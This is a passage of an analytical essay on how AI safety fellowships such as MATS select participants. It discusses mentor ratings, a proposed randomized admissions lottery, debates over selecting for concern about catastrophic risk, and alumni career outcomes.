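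The five-hour engineering task that Anthropic and OpenAI set for some applicants in summer 2026 is another measure that doesn't depend on a mentor's impression. MATS reports that among the 87 people who completed it, the rank correlation between task scores and that year's coding test was 0.15 (interval −0.08 to 0.36), which is lower than one might expect for two programming tests. But all 87 had already passed several stages of selection, and their scores might have agreed more closely in the full pool.

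### Did changing the process produce better fellows?

MATS could also have learned from changes in its own selection process. Each stream reviewed its own applicants until the ninth cohort, when MATS added some central review. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives the average ratings.

| Cohort | Fellows | Average overall rating | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
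| Seventh | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Eighth | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Ninth | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

The analyst sees no clear improvement and suggests that the quality of the applicants matters more than how MATS chooses among them. The averages are similar, but the ninth cohort's is the highest, and its share of fellows rated 8 or higher is well above the 25–35% the analyst gives as the usual range. The rise from the eighth cohort is a little too large to dismiss as chance.

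A higher average rating would still be poor evidence that central review worked, because MATS changed how it collected the ratings between cohorts and different mentors took part. Mentors might also judge fellows against one another or against what they have come to expect, in which case the average could stay near 7.3 even if every cohort were better than the last. A stable average is therefore poor evidence that selection makes no difference.

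### A study that could settle more

The best way to find out which qualities matter would be to admit some applicants at random. MATS could do this without asking mentors to take anyone they had rejected. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 189 applicants and MATS made 126 offers. It could have made offers to the strongest 80 as usual, then chosen 46 of the other 109 at random, matching each mentor only with applicants that mentor had ranked.

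Before the draw, separate reviewers would score aptitude, engagement with arguments and stated concern, without seeing one another's scores, so that a good impression of someone's code couldn't raise their score for concern. At the end, researchers who didn't know the fellows or their scores would grade the work. If fellows with higher concern scores did better work than others of equal aptitude, that would be much stronger evidence than a mentor's rating of mission alignment.

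Comparing the people who lost the draw with those who won would show how much the fellowship itself helped. It would also show whether the scores predicted what people achieved without a place, which MATS can't learn from its fellows.

MATS would need five rounds with 46 lottery places each to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, which takes about 194 people. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 with the same probability would take nearly 800. Several programmes could reach these sample sizes sooner by using the same scores and outcome measures, though a score for concern might predict different things at ERA and at LASR Labs.

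Mentors might object, since they volunteer their time and would prefer to supervise their first choices. Their loss would depend on how good their rankings are, which the study would also measure.

This lottery would still leave out the roughly 2,000 people whom no mentor ranked. MATS could pay a random sample of all its applicants, including those it had rejected early, to do a short research task, and have people grade the results without knowing who wrote them. A few hours of work can't replace three months of research as evidence, but it would show whether the coding test and the composite score identify people who can't do the research.

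Researchers would also need to follow everyone for several years. Only 14% of the ninth cohort's fellows had a publication after about six months, compared with 76% after about two years for fellows whose last cohort was the sixth. The effects of concern may also take longer to appear than those of aptitude. Someone who doesn't care much about AI risk could do excellent research for three months and then leave the field for a better-paid job, but a mentor's rating would reflect only the research.

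## Should programmes select for concern about catastrophic risk?

Much of the case for selecting on concern comes from the worry that fellows will go on to jobs at AI companies making models more powerful, a worry MATS had to answer early on. A fellow who does three months of excellent research and then leaves the field has at least done the research, but if the fellow takes one of those jobs, people who fear more powerful models may think the fellowship did more harm than good.

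### MATS's answer in 2023

In May 2023, Ryan Kidd, then co-executive director of MATS, replied to critics who thought training programmes were enlarging the field too fast. The critics expected too few jobs for the new researchers, more talent going into making AI systems more powerful, and too many newcomers who were naive or deferred to their mentors.

On whether it contributes to AI capabilities, MATS argued that most of its fellows would have gone into AI anyway. The median fellow was a master's or PhD student in a subject such as machine learning or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS also tried to attract people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risk by advertising mainly in AI safety circles, paying much less than an industry internship, and expecting applicants to know the basics and engage earnestly with difficult safety questions.

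Low pay is probably the one of these barriers that has weakened most. MATS was much less well known in 2022, when it accepted a third of its applicants. In a 2025 alumni survey, 30 people credited MATS with strengthening their CVs. Someone who wants a well-paid job at an AI company now has a selfish reason to live on less for three months.

MATS also roughly estimated that the good done by one more typical fellow working on safety would outweigh the harm done by five to ten more typical capabilities researchers, because many capabilities researchers did fairly pointless work and safety had easier problems left to solve. Even if each cohort produced a few capabilities researchers, which MATS thought very unlikely, it expected the other fellows to do far more good than those few did harm.

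If that estimate is right, keeping people out of capabilities is a weak reason to filter for concern. Suppose a safety researcher counts as +1 and a capabilities researcher as −0.2, the more pessimistic end of MATS's range. A fellow who goes into capabilities instead of safety is then a loss of 1.2, while one who takes an unrelated job is a loss of 1.0. Most of the loss in the first case therefore comes from giving the place to someone who didn't stay in safety.

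But the estimate was for typical capabilities researchers, and someone who joins a leading AI company after training at MATS wouldn't be typical. If that person did as much harm as 50 typical researchers, one such departure would cancel out the work of five to ten fellows.

MATS's point that its fellows would have gone into AI anyway is also an argument against filtering for concern. Suppose Ana, who enjoys the problems, is heading for a capabilities job, and MATS has a 30% chance of persuading her to work on safety instead. By the same scoring, her place is worth 0.3 × 1.2, or 0.36. Clara is more worried, already has a 60% chance of a career in safety because of it, and would otherwise do something harmless. If MATS raises her chance to 90%, her place is worth 0.30. These chances are invented, but they show that admitting the more worried applicant doesn't always do more good, because the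 result depends on how persuasive the programme is.

It can also be hard to say who has moved from safety to capabilities research. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, has asked whether anyone can draw a clear line between alignment research and capabilities research. If the two are very similar, he writes, it is hard to justify treating one as extremely good and the other as extremely bad.

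### The argument over MATS fellows in 2025

Kidd returned to the growth of the field in November 2025, in *AI safety undervalues founders*. The post was mostly about giving more status to people who start organisations, but it also discussed the fear that rapid growth would lower the field's quality. Kidd found this fear hard to understand, because he thought programmes such as MATS could keep their standards high however many people applied.

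Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that the people a programme tries to filter out think they deserve a place, so they learn to look like the people who get one. He said this makes every way of judging talent less reliable.

Growth can cause a similar problem even if nobody learns to fake concern. Suppose 100 people apply, of whom 60 care about the risk, and reviewers approve 80% of those who care and 20% of the rest. They approve 48 who care and eight who don't. Later the programme becomes prestigious and 2,000 people apply, of whom 300 care. At the same approval rates, reviewers now approve 240 who care and 340 who don't.

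Kidd replied that MATS had raised its bar with every cohort for four years. Habryka was astonished, because he thought the typical fellow had clearly been getting worse. He claimed that by the end of the programme half the fellows "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all". He thought recent fellows might be better at machine learning but would contribute less to the field.

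Kidd said this was wrong in his experience. He pointed out that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025, and said that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently risen. The acceptance rate didn't reassure Habryka, because he was worried about a flood of applicants.

The ratings show neither the consistent rise that Kidd described nor the steady decline that Habryka saw. The average rose slightly in the seventh cohort and fell back in the eighth, the most recent when Kidd wrote, and MATS later called the distribution "remarkably stable". However, the ratings combine technical and other qualities, so technical ability alone could have risen.

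One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders*, who had been a MATS fellow in both the fourth and eighth cohorts, thought Habryka was partly right. They said that some fellows in the eighth cohort seemed never to have really thought about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. They also said that the fourth cohort had more very impressive people but also more very incompetent ones. Another commenter suggested that people who had been interested in safety for years had mostly applied to the early cohorts, so later ones would contain fewer of them whatever MATS selected for.

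### Knowing the arguments and caring about the risk

Habryka suspected that mentors' ratings had risen because more mentors wanted only machine-learning skill. Kidd agreed that a growing number of mentors cared mainly about the ability to carry out research and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. He called this "a feature, not a bug". He added that most of the technical mentors Habryka rated highly seemed to have the same preference, and thought fellows could learn strategy on the job.

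Habryka accepted that people can often learn strategy and research taste that way, but he felt "very doomy about recruiting people who don't seem to care deeply about x-risk" (existential risk). He expected the mentors he most admired to agree.

Habryka began by complaining about fellows who couldn't explain the risk, which is a failure to engage with the arguments, but ended by complaining about fellows who didn't care about it. Emil could explain the case for existential risk very well and then say why he doubts it, while Clara cares deeply but might explain the case badly. A programme that wanted to satisfy Habryka would have to decide which fault was worse.

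The former fellow who had attended twice proposed a test that deals with only the first. Without internet access, applicants would answer questions such as why a system trained by reinforcement learning might come to seek power. Emil would do well on this test, and so could anyone who had revised for it. The former fellow also suggested that MATS say openly on its website that AI could kill everyone, which might put off people who just want something good for their CV.

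Ngo, also a MATS mentor, disagreed with Habryka for a different reason. He was "not very sold" on caring about existential risk as a key measure for technical researchers. He wanted people determined to understand how intelligence works, and thought concern was only sometimes a good proxy for that. He didn't think MATS was selecting for this curiosity either, because most of the projects he saw at a recent poster session seemed fairly shallow.

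Ngo spent an internship in 2017 mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety, and wrote a few blog posts. For his latest group of fellows, he chose people who seemed happy to do the same. He advertises for fellows in MATS's *Richard Ngo*, where he requires no qualifications and looks for "very clear and curious thinking", which applicants can demonstrate in many ways, including blog posts and creative projects. The best candidates will probably have something interesting to say about his existing work.

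That is close to a pure test of engagement with arguments, though the arguments are as much about intelligence as about risk. Emil would suit it well. But MATS says another of Ngo's streams is mainly for people with strong mathematical backgrounds who have read his work and find it interesting. Newcomers might therefore still be at a disadvantage. One applicant, who was new to AI and had no PhD or coding skills, told Ngo it had been very hard to find a mentor who would make room for thinking.

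Habryka then narrowed his claim, explaining that he had been thinking about whom he would hire at Lightcone, where he wanted people who supported the organisation's mission. He still thought concern was more valuable for the field as a whole than Ngo did, but he felt much less strongly about that. He could imagine being excited about a programme like MATS devoted to understanding intelligence.

So they may have disagreed less than they seemed to, but none of them had evidence that concerned fellows do better work or stay in AI safety longer.

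### Filtering more strictly

According to MATS, Chris Ackerman argued in an internal memo that the programme should filter graduating fellows for AI safety more aggressively. The 2026 analysis doesn't reproduce the memo's reasoning, but says that MATS made mission alignment a separate part of its planning for the autumn 2026 round.

The risk-ranking results, which the analyst offers as partial evidence for or against the memo, are weak evidence either way. Mentors were more likely to choose applicants who ordered the risks as MATS did, but the results don't cover what those applicants went on to do. If anything, they suggest that a filter would partly repeat a choice mentors were already making.

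The word "graduating" in MATS's description may be important. Fellows can apply to continue for another six months, and Kidd said that MATS had recently accepted 75% of a cohort for this extension. By then, a mentor has worked with a fellow for about three months and may know whether they talk about safety when nobody is assessing them. Selecting for concern at that point would rely on much better evidence than an application form provides, but it would also give fellows a reason to act concerned during those three months.

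How much ability MATS would lose by filtering applicants for concern depends on how strict the filter is. Suppose 2,200 people apply for 120 places, their application scores correlate at 0.5 with the quality of their research, and concern is unrelated to either. If MATS takes the applicants with the highest scores, the average fellow does better research than about 84% of applicants. This falls to 80% if MATS first removes the less concerned half, and to 64% if it considers only the most concerned tenth.

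A mild filter would therefore do little harm, as long as many good people apply. It would do even less if concerned applicants also tend to be more able. But a stream that needs a rare skill may have only three suitable applicants, and rejecting one of them for seeming unworried would be a serious loss. These figures also depend on MATS measuring concern accurately. A filter on stated concern would reject Ana if she is worried but hasn't thought to mention it.

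### Would concern keep people out of capabilities?

A commenter on Kidd's post had helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit people at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's most obvious effect was on a participant who at first seemed uninterested in working on AI safety but had decided to do so by the end of their conversations. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI.

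A question about motivation would probably not have stopped this person, who after the workshop would have answered it well. The commenter still thought the workshops had done more good than harm. But recruiters know little about the people they influence and can't control what those people do next.

Concern about catastrophic risk can even lead people to build powerful AI. Habryka remarked that the central examples of founders in AI safety are surely the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Someone who thinks that AI could be catastrophic, and that other developers are careless, may conclude that the safest plan is to build it first. Clara might reason this way, and testing how worried she is would not rule that out.

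A programme wants to know how an applicant would act on her worry about catastrophic risk. An interviewer could ask what kind of job she would refuse and why, or what would make her leave a safety team whose research was mainly improving the company's products. Her answers could still change once she had an offer, but the programme would learn more from them than from her level of alarm.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives a reason to select for a broader motive. He thinks "flexible, impact-obsessed people are very useful" because they try very hard to do the right thing. Such people would presumably change projects if they learned that their current work was useless, while Ana might not if she still found it interesting. Emil could be this sort of person too, since wanting to do as much good as possible doesn't commit him to any view about how likely catastrophe is.

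### What selecting for concern could lose

Kidd thinks people who worry about AI tend to be sceptical, cautious and drawn to theory, whereas people who start organisations are more willing to take risks. If so, selecting for concern will tend to exclude them. He suggests the field should make up for this by recruiting more founders.

A commenter called Cleo objected that founders in AI safety should be cautious. Investors in ordinary companies can back reckless founders because they can't lose more than they invest, while one success can pay for many failures. An AI safety organisation could do as much harm as good, so backing many risky ones doesn't guarantee a good result on average. If Cleo is right, caution is part of the job, and a filter that favours cautious people may be useful. Kidd's argument is more convincing for organisations that could do little damage, such as a training programme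 or a podcast.

Another commenter, who also works on building the field, suspected that Habryka was "prioritising vibes over winning". The commenter thought a small community of people with similar values is more comfortable, but the field may need to grow a lot. Habryka's position reminded them of effective altruists who say they can hire only other effective altruists, when they may just not be good enough at managing anyone else. The commenter admitted that this reaction might be unfair.

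Banks and consulting firms manage to employ thousands of people who joined for money or status, but they can usually tell whether someone's work is making a profit. The same commenter conceded that AI safety has much poorer feedback, so it is harder to notice someone who is only trying to look good. Concern would therefore matter less for work that is easy to check. If Ana builds a tool that other researchers need, they will soon find out whether it works, but if she spends a year developing a theory that nobody can test, they have to trust her to care whether it is true.

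Selecting for concern could also reduce disagreement. If 20% of fellows doubt that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, a randomly chosen discussion group of eight has an 83% chance of including at least one of them. If selection reduces the doubters to 5%, the chance falls to 34%, and most groups will discuss the risk without a doubter.

MATS has taken this problem seriously, at least among people who accept that there is a risk. In 2023 it told fellows to "download but don't defer" when learning how their mentors thought. It invited seminar speakers who disagreed about alignment and housed fellows from different streams together. Some fellows had switched mentors when their interests changed. A month into the main programme, fellows had to submit research plans that identified the threat they were working on and explained how their project would help.

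When another commenter worried that funders and AI companies had too much influence on the field, Kidd replied that MATS maintained a "broad church" of research. It chose some mentors specifically for diversity, included people with divergent views on the committee that selected mentors, and required people to declare conflicts of interest.

With these measures, participants could still disagree widely about how to prevent a catastrophe but very little about whether one is likely. That may be enough for a fellowship in interpretability, where a sceptic and a believer can run the same experiment. It is less suitable for a programme on AI policy, because what a government should do depends partly on how strong the case for catastrophic risk is.

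A programme could reasonably reply that sceptics can find jobs and research funding elsewhere, and that it doesn't owe them any of its limited places. But Emil would be useful to the other fellows even if he never changed his mind, because he could show them where their argument is weakest.

### Where the alumni went

MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. In his discussion with critics, Kidd estimated that only about 2% worked on capabilities at leading AI companies. These figures suggest that MATS's selection is not failing to keep people in safety.

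However, Kidd also said that about 22% of all alumni worked on safety at for-profit companies, and he acknowledged that some critics might regard this work as "safetywashing", or making a company look safer than it is. Counting all of it as capabilities work would be extreme, but it would reduce the ratio to 58 to 24, or about 2.4 to 1, so the result depends heavily on what counts as safety.

The alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 seems to give more detail. It had 123 respondents, and MATS reports where 106 of them worked. Its percentages imply these numbers:

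| Latest cohort | Respondents | At an AI safety organisation | At a leading AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth or fifth | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| Sixth | 23 | 23 | 18 |
| Seventh | 30 | 28 | 22 |
| Eighth | 33 | 32 | 31 |
| All | 106 | 101 | 86 |

On these figures, 95% of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a leading AI company. At least 81 people would have to be in both columns. A member of Anthropic's safety team might reasonably count as both, but the second column is very hard to reconcile with Kidd's estimates and probably contains an error. The first column doesn't match MATS's written summary either. The summary gives the share at safety organisations as "50–80%+" across cohorts, while the table has no cohort below 83%.

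Even if the table were accurate, it would look too favourable, because alumni chose whether to respond. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond, and advises using the survey only as an upper bound. MATS had trained 446 people by the time it advertised its summer 2026 round. If about 400 of them could have answered the survey, the 123 responses came from fewer than a third of those eligible. Almost a third of the people in the table were also from the eighth cohort, which took place that summer, so they had had little time to leave the field.

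Even if the 80% figure is exactly right, it doesn't show that selecting for concern works. People who apply to an AI safety fellowship mostly want jobs in AI safety, and MATS then gives them training and contacts that help them get one. In the survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their skills, 24 with professional connections, and 21 with a mentor's reference. Whether Ana and Clara stay in safety might depend on whether someone, such as a mentor's colleague, offers them a job.

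MATS reviewers scored applicants' motivation in the eighth and ninth cohorts, so MATS could compare where fellows with high and low scores are working in 2028. This would show whether the scores predicted who stayed, at least among people it admitted. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 90% staying, MATS would need about 200 people in each group. The two cohorts had about 200 fellows in total, so MATS would need to include more cohorts or accept that it could reliably detect only a larger difference.

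Kidd has suggested following people from several training programmes over time, including PIBBSS and ERA. That would give a larger sample, but people choose which programmes to apply to. If ERA's alumni stayed in safety longer than SPAR's, it might be because ERA asks for commitment to its mission, or because people who can give up ten weeks for a full-time fellowship were more committed to begin with.

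### Courses, fellowships and jobs

Selecting for concern makes least sense for an introductory course, where admitting the wrong person takes up only one seat in a discussion group and participants can become concerned later. Greenblatt values retreats partly because they make things feel much more real to people. A course with too few places can ask what applicants would do with what they learn, and give the undecided the same chance as the worried.

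A fellowship has more to lose than a course. MATS gives each fellow a stipend and months of a mentor's attention but can't tell them what to do afterwards, so it has good reason to ask whether they intend to stay in safety and what might change their minds. It could also test whether they understand the arguments, especially if their project requires them to decide which risks matter. It could do both without favouring applicants who are more alarmed. A mentor who has already chosen a well-defined engineering project could reasonably care less about applicants' plans and their grasp of the arguments.

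Kidd expects the balance to shift as AI runs more of the experiments. Mentors might then value knowledge of strategy again. If that happens, Emil's inability to program will matter less, and fellows who can carry out instructions but can't judge which research is worth doing will be easier to replace.

For some jobs, employers have less reason than fellowships or courses to select for concern, because they can tell staff what to work on and dismiss them if they don't do it. A good accountant can help a safety organisation without having any opinion about AI. But in a small organisation, people make many decisions that nobody checks, and the wrong motive could affect all of them. That makes Habryka's preference for people who support Lightcone's mission easy to understand.

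It also matters whether an employee has someone to defer to. In the same discussion, Neel Nanda advised people to get some experience in the field before founding an organisation. He wrote that founders constantly have to judge what is best, don't really have mentors to rely on, unlike people in many entry-level safety jobs, and often get no feedback when they are wrong. An employer could likewise ask much more about motive and judgement when hiring a research director than when hiring an engineer. Anthropic already asks for different motives from fellows in different workstreams.
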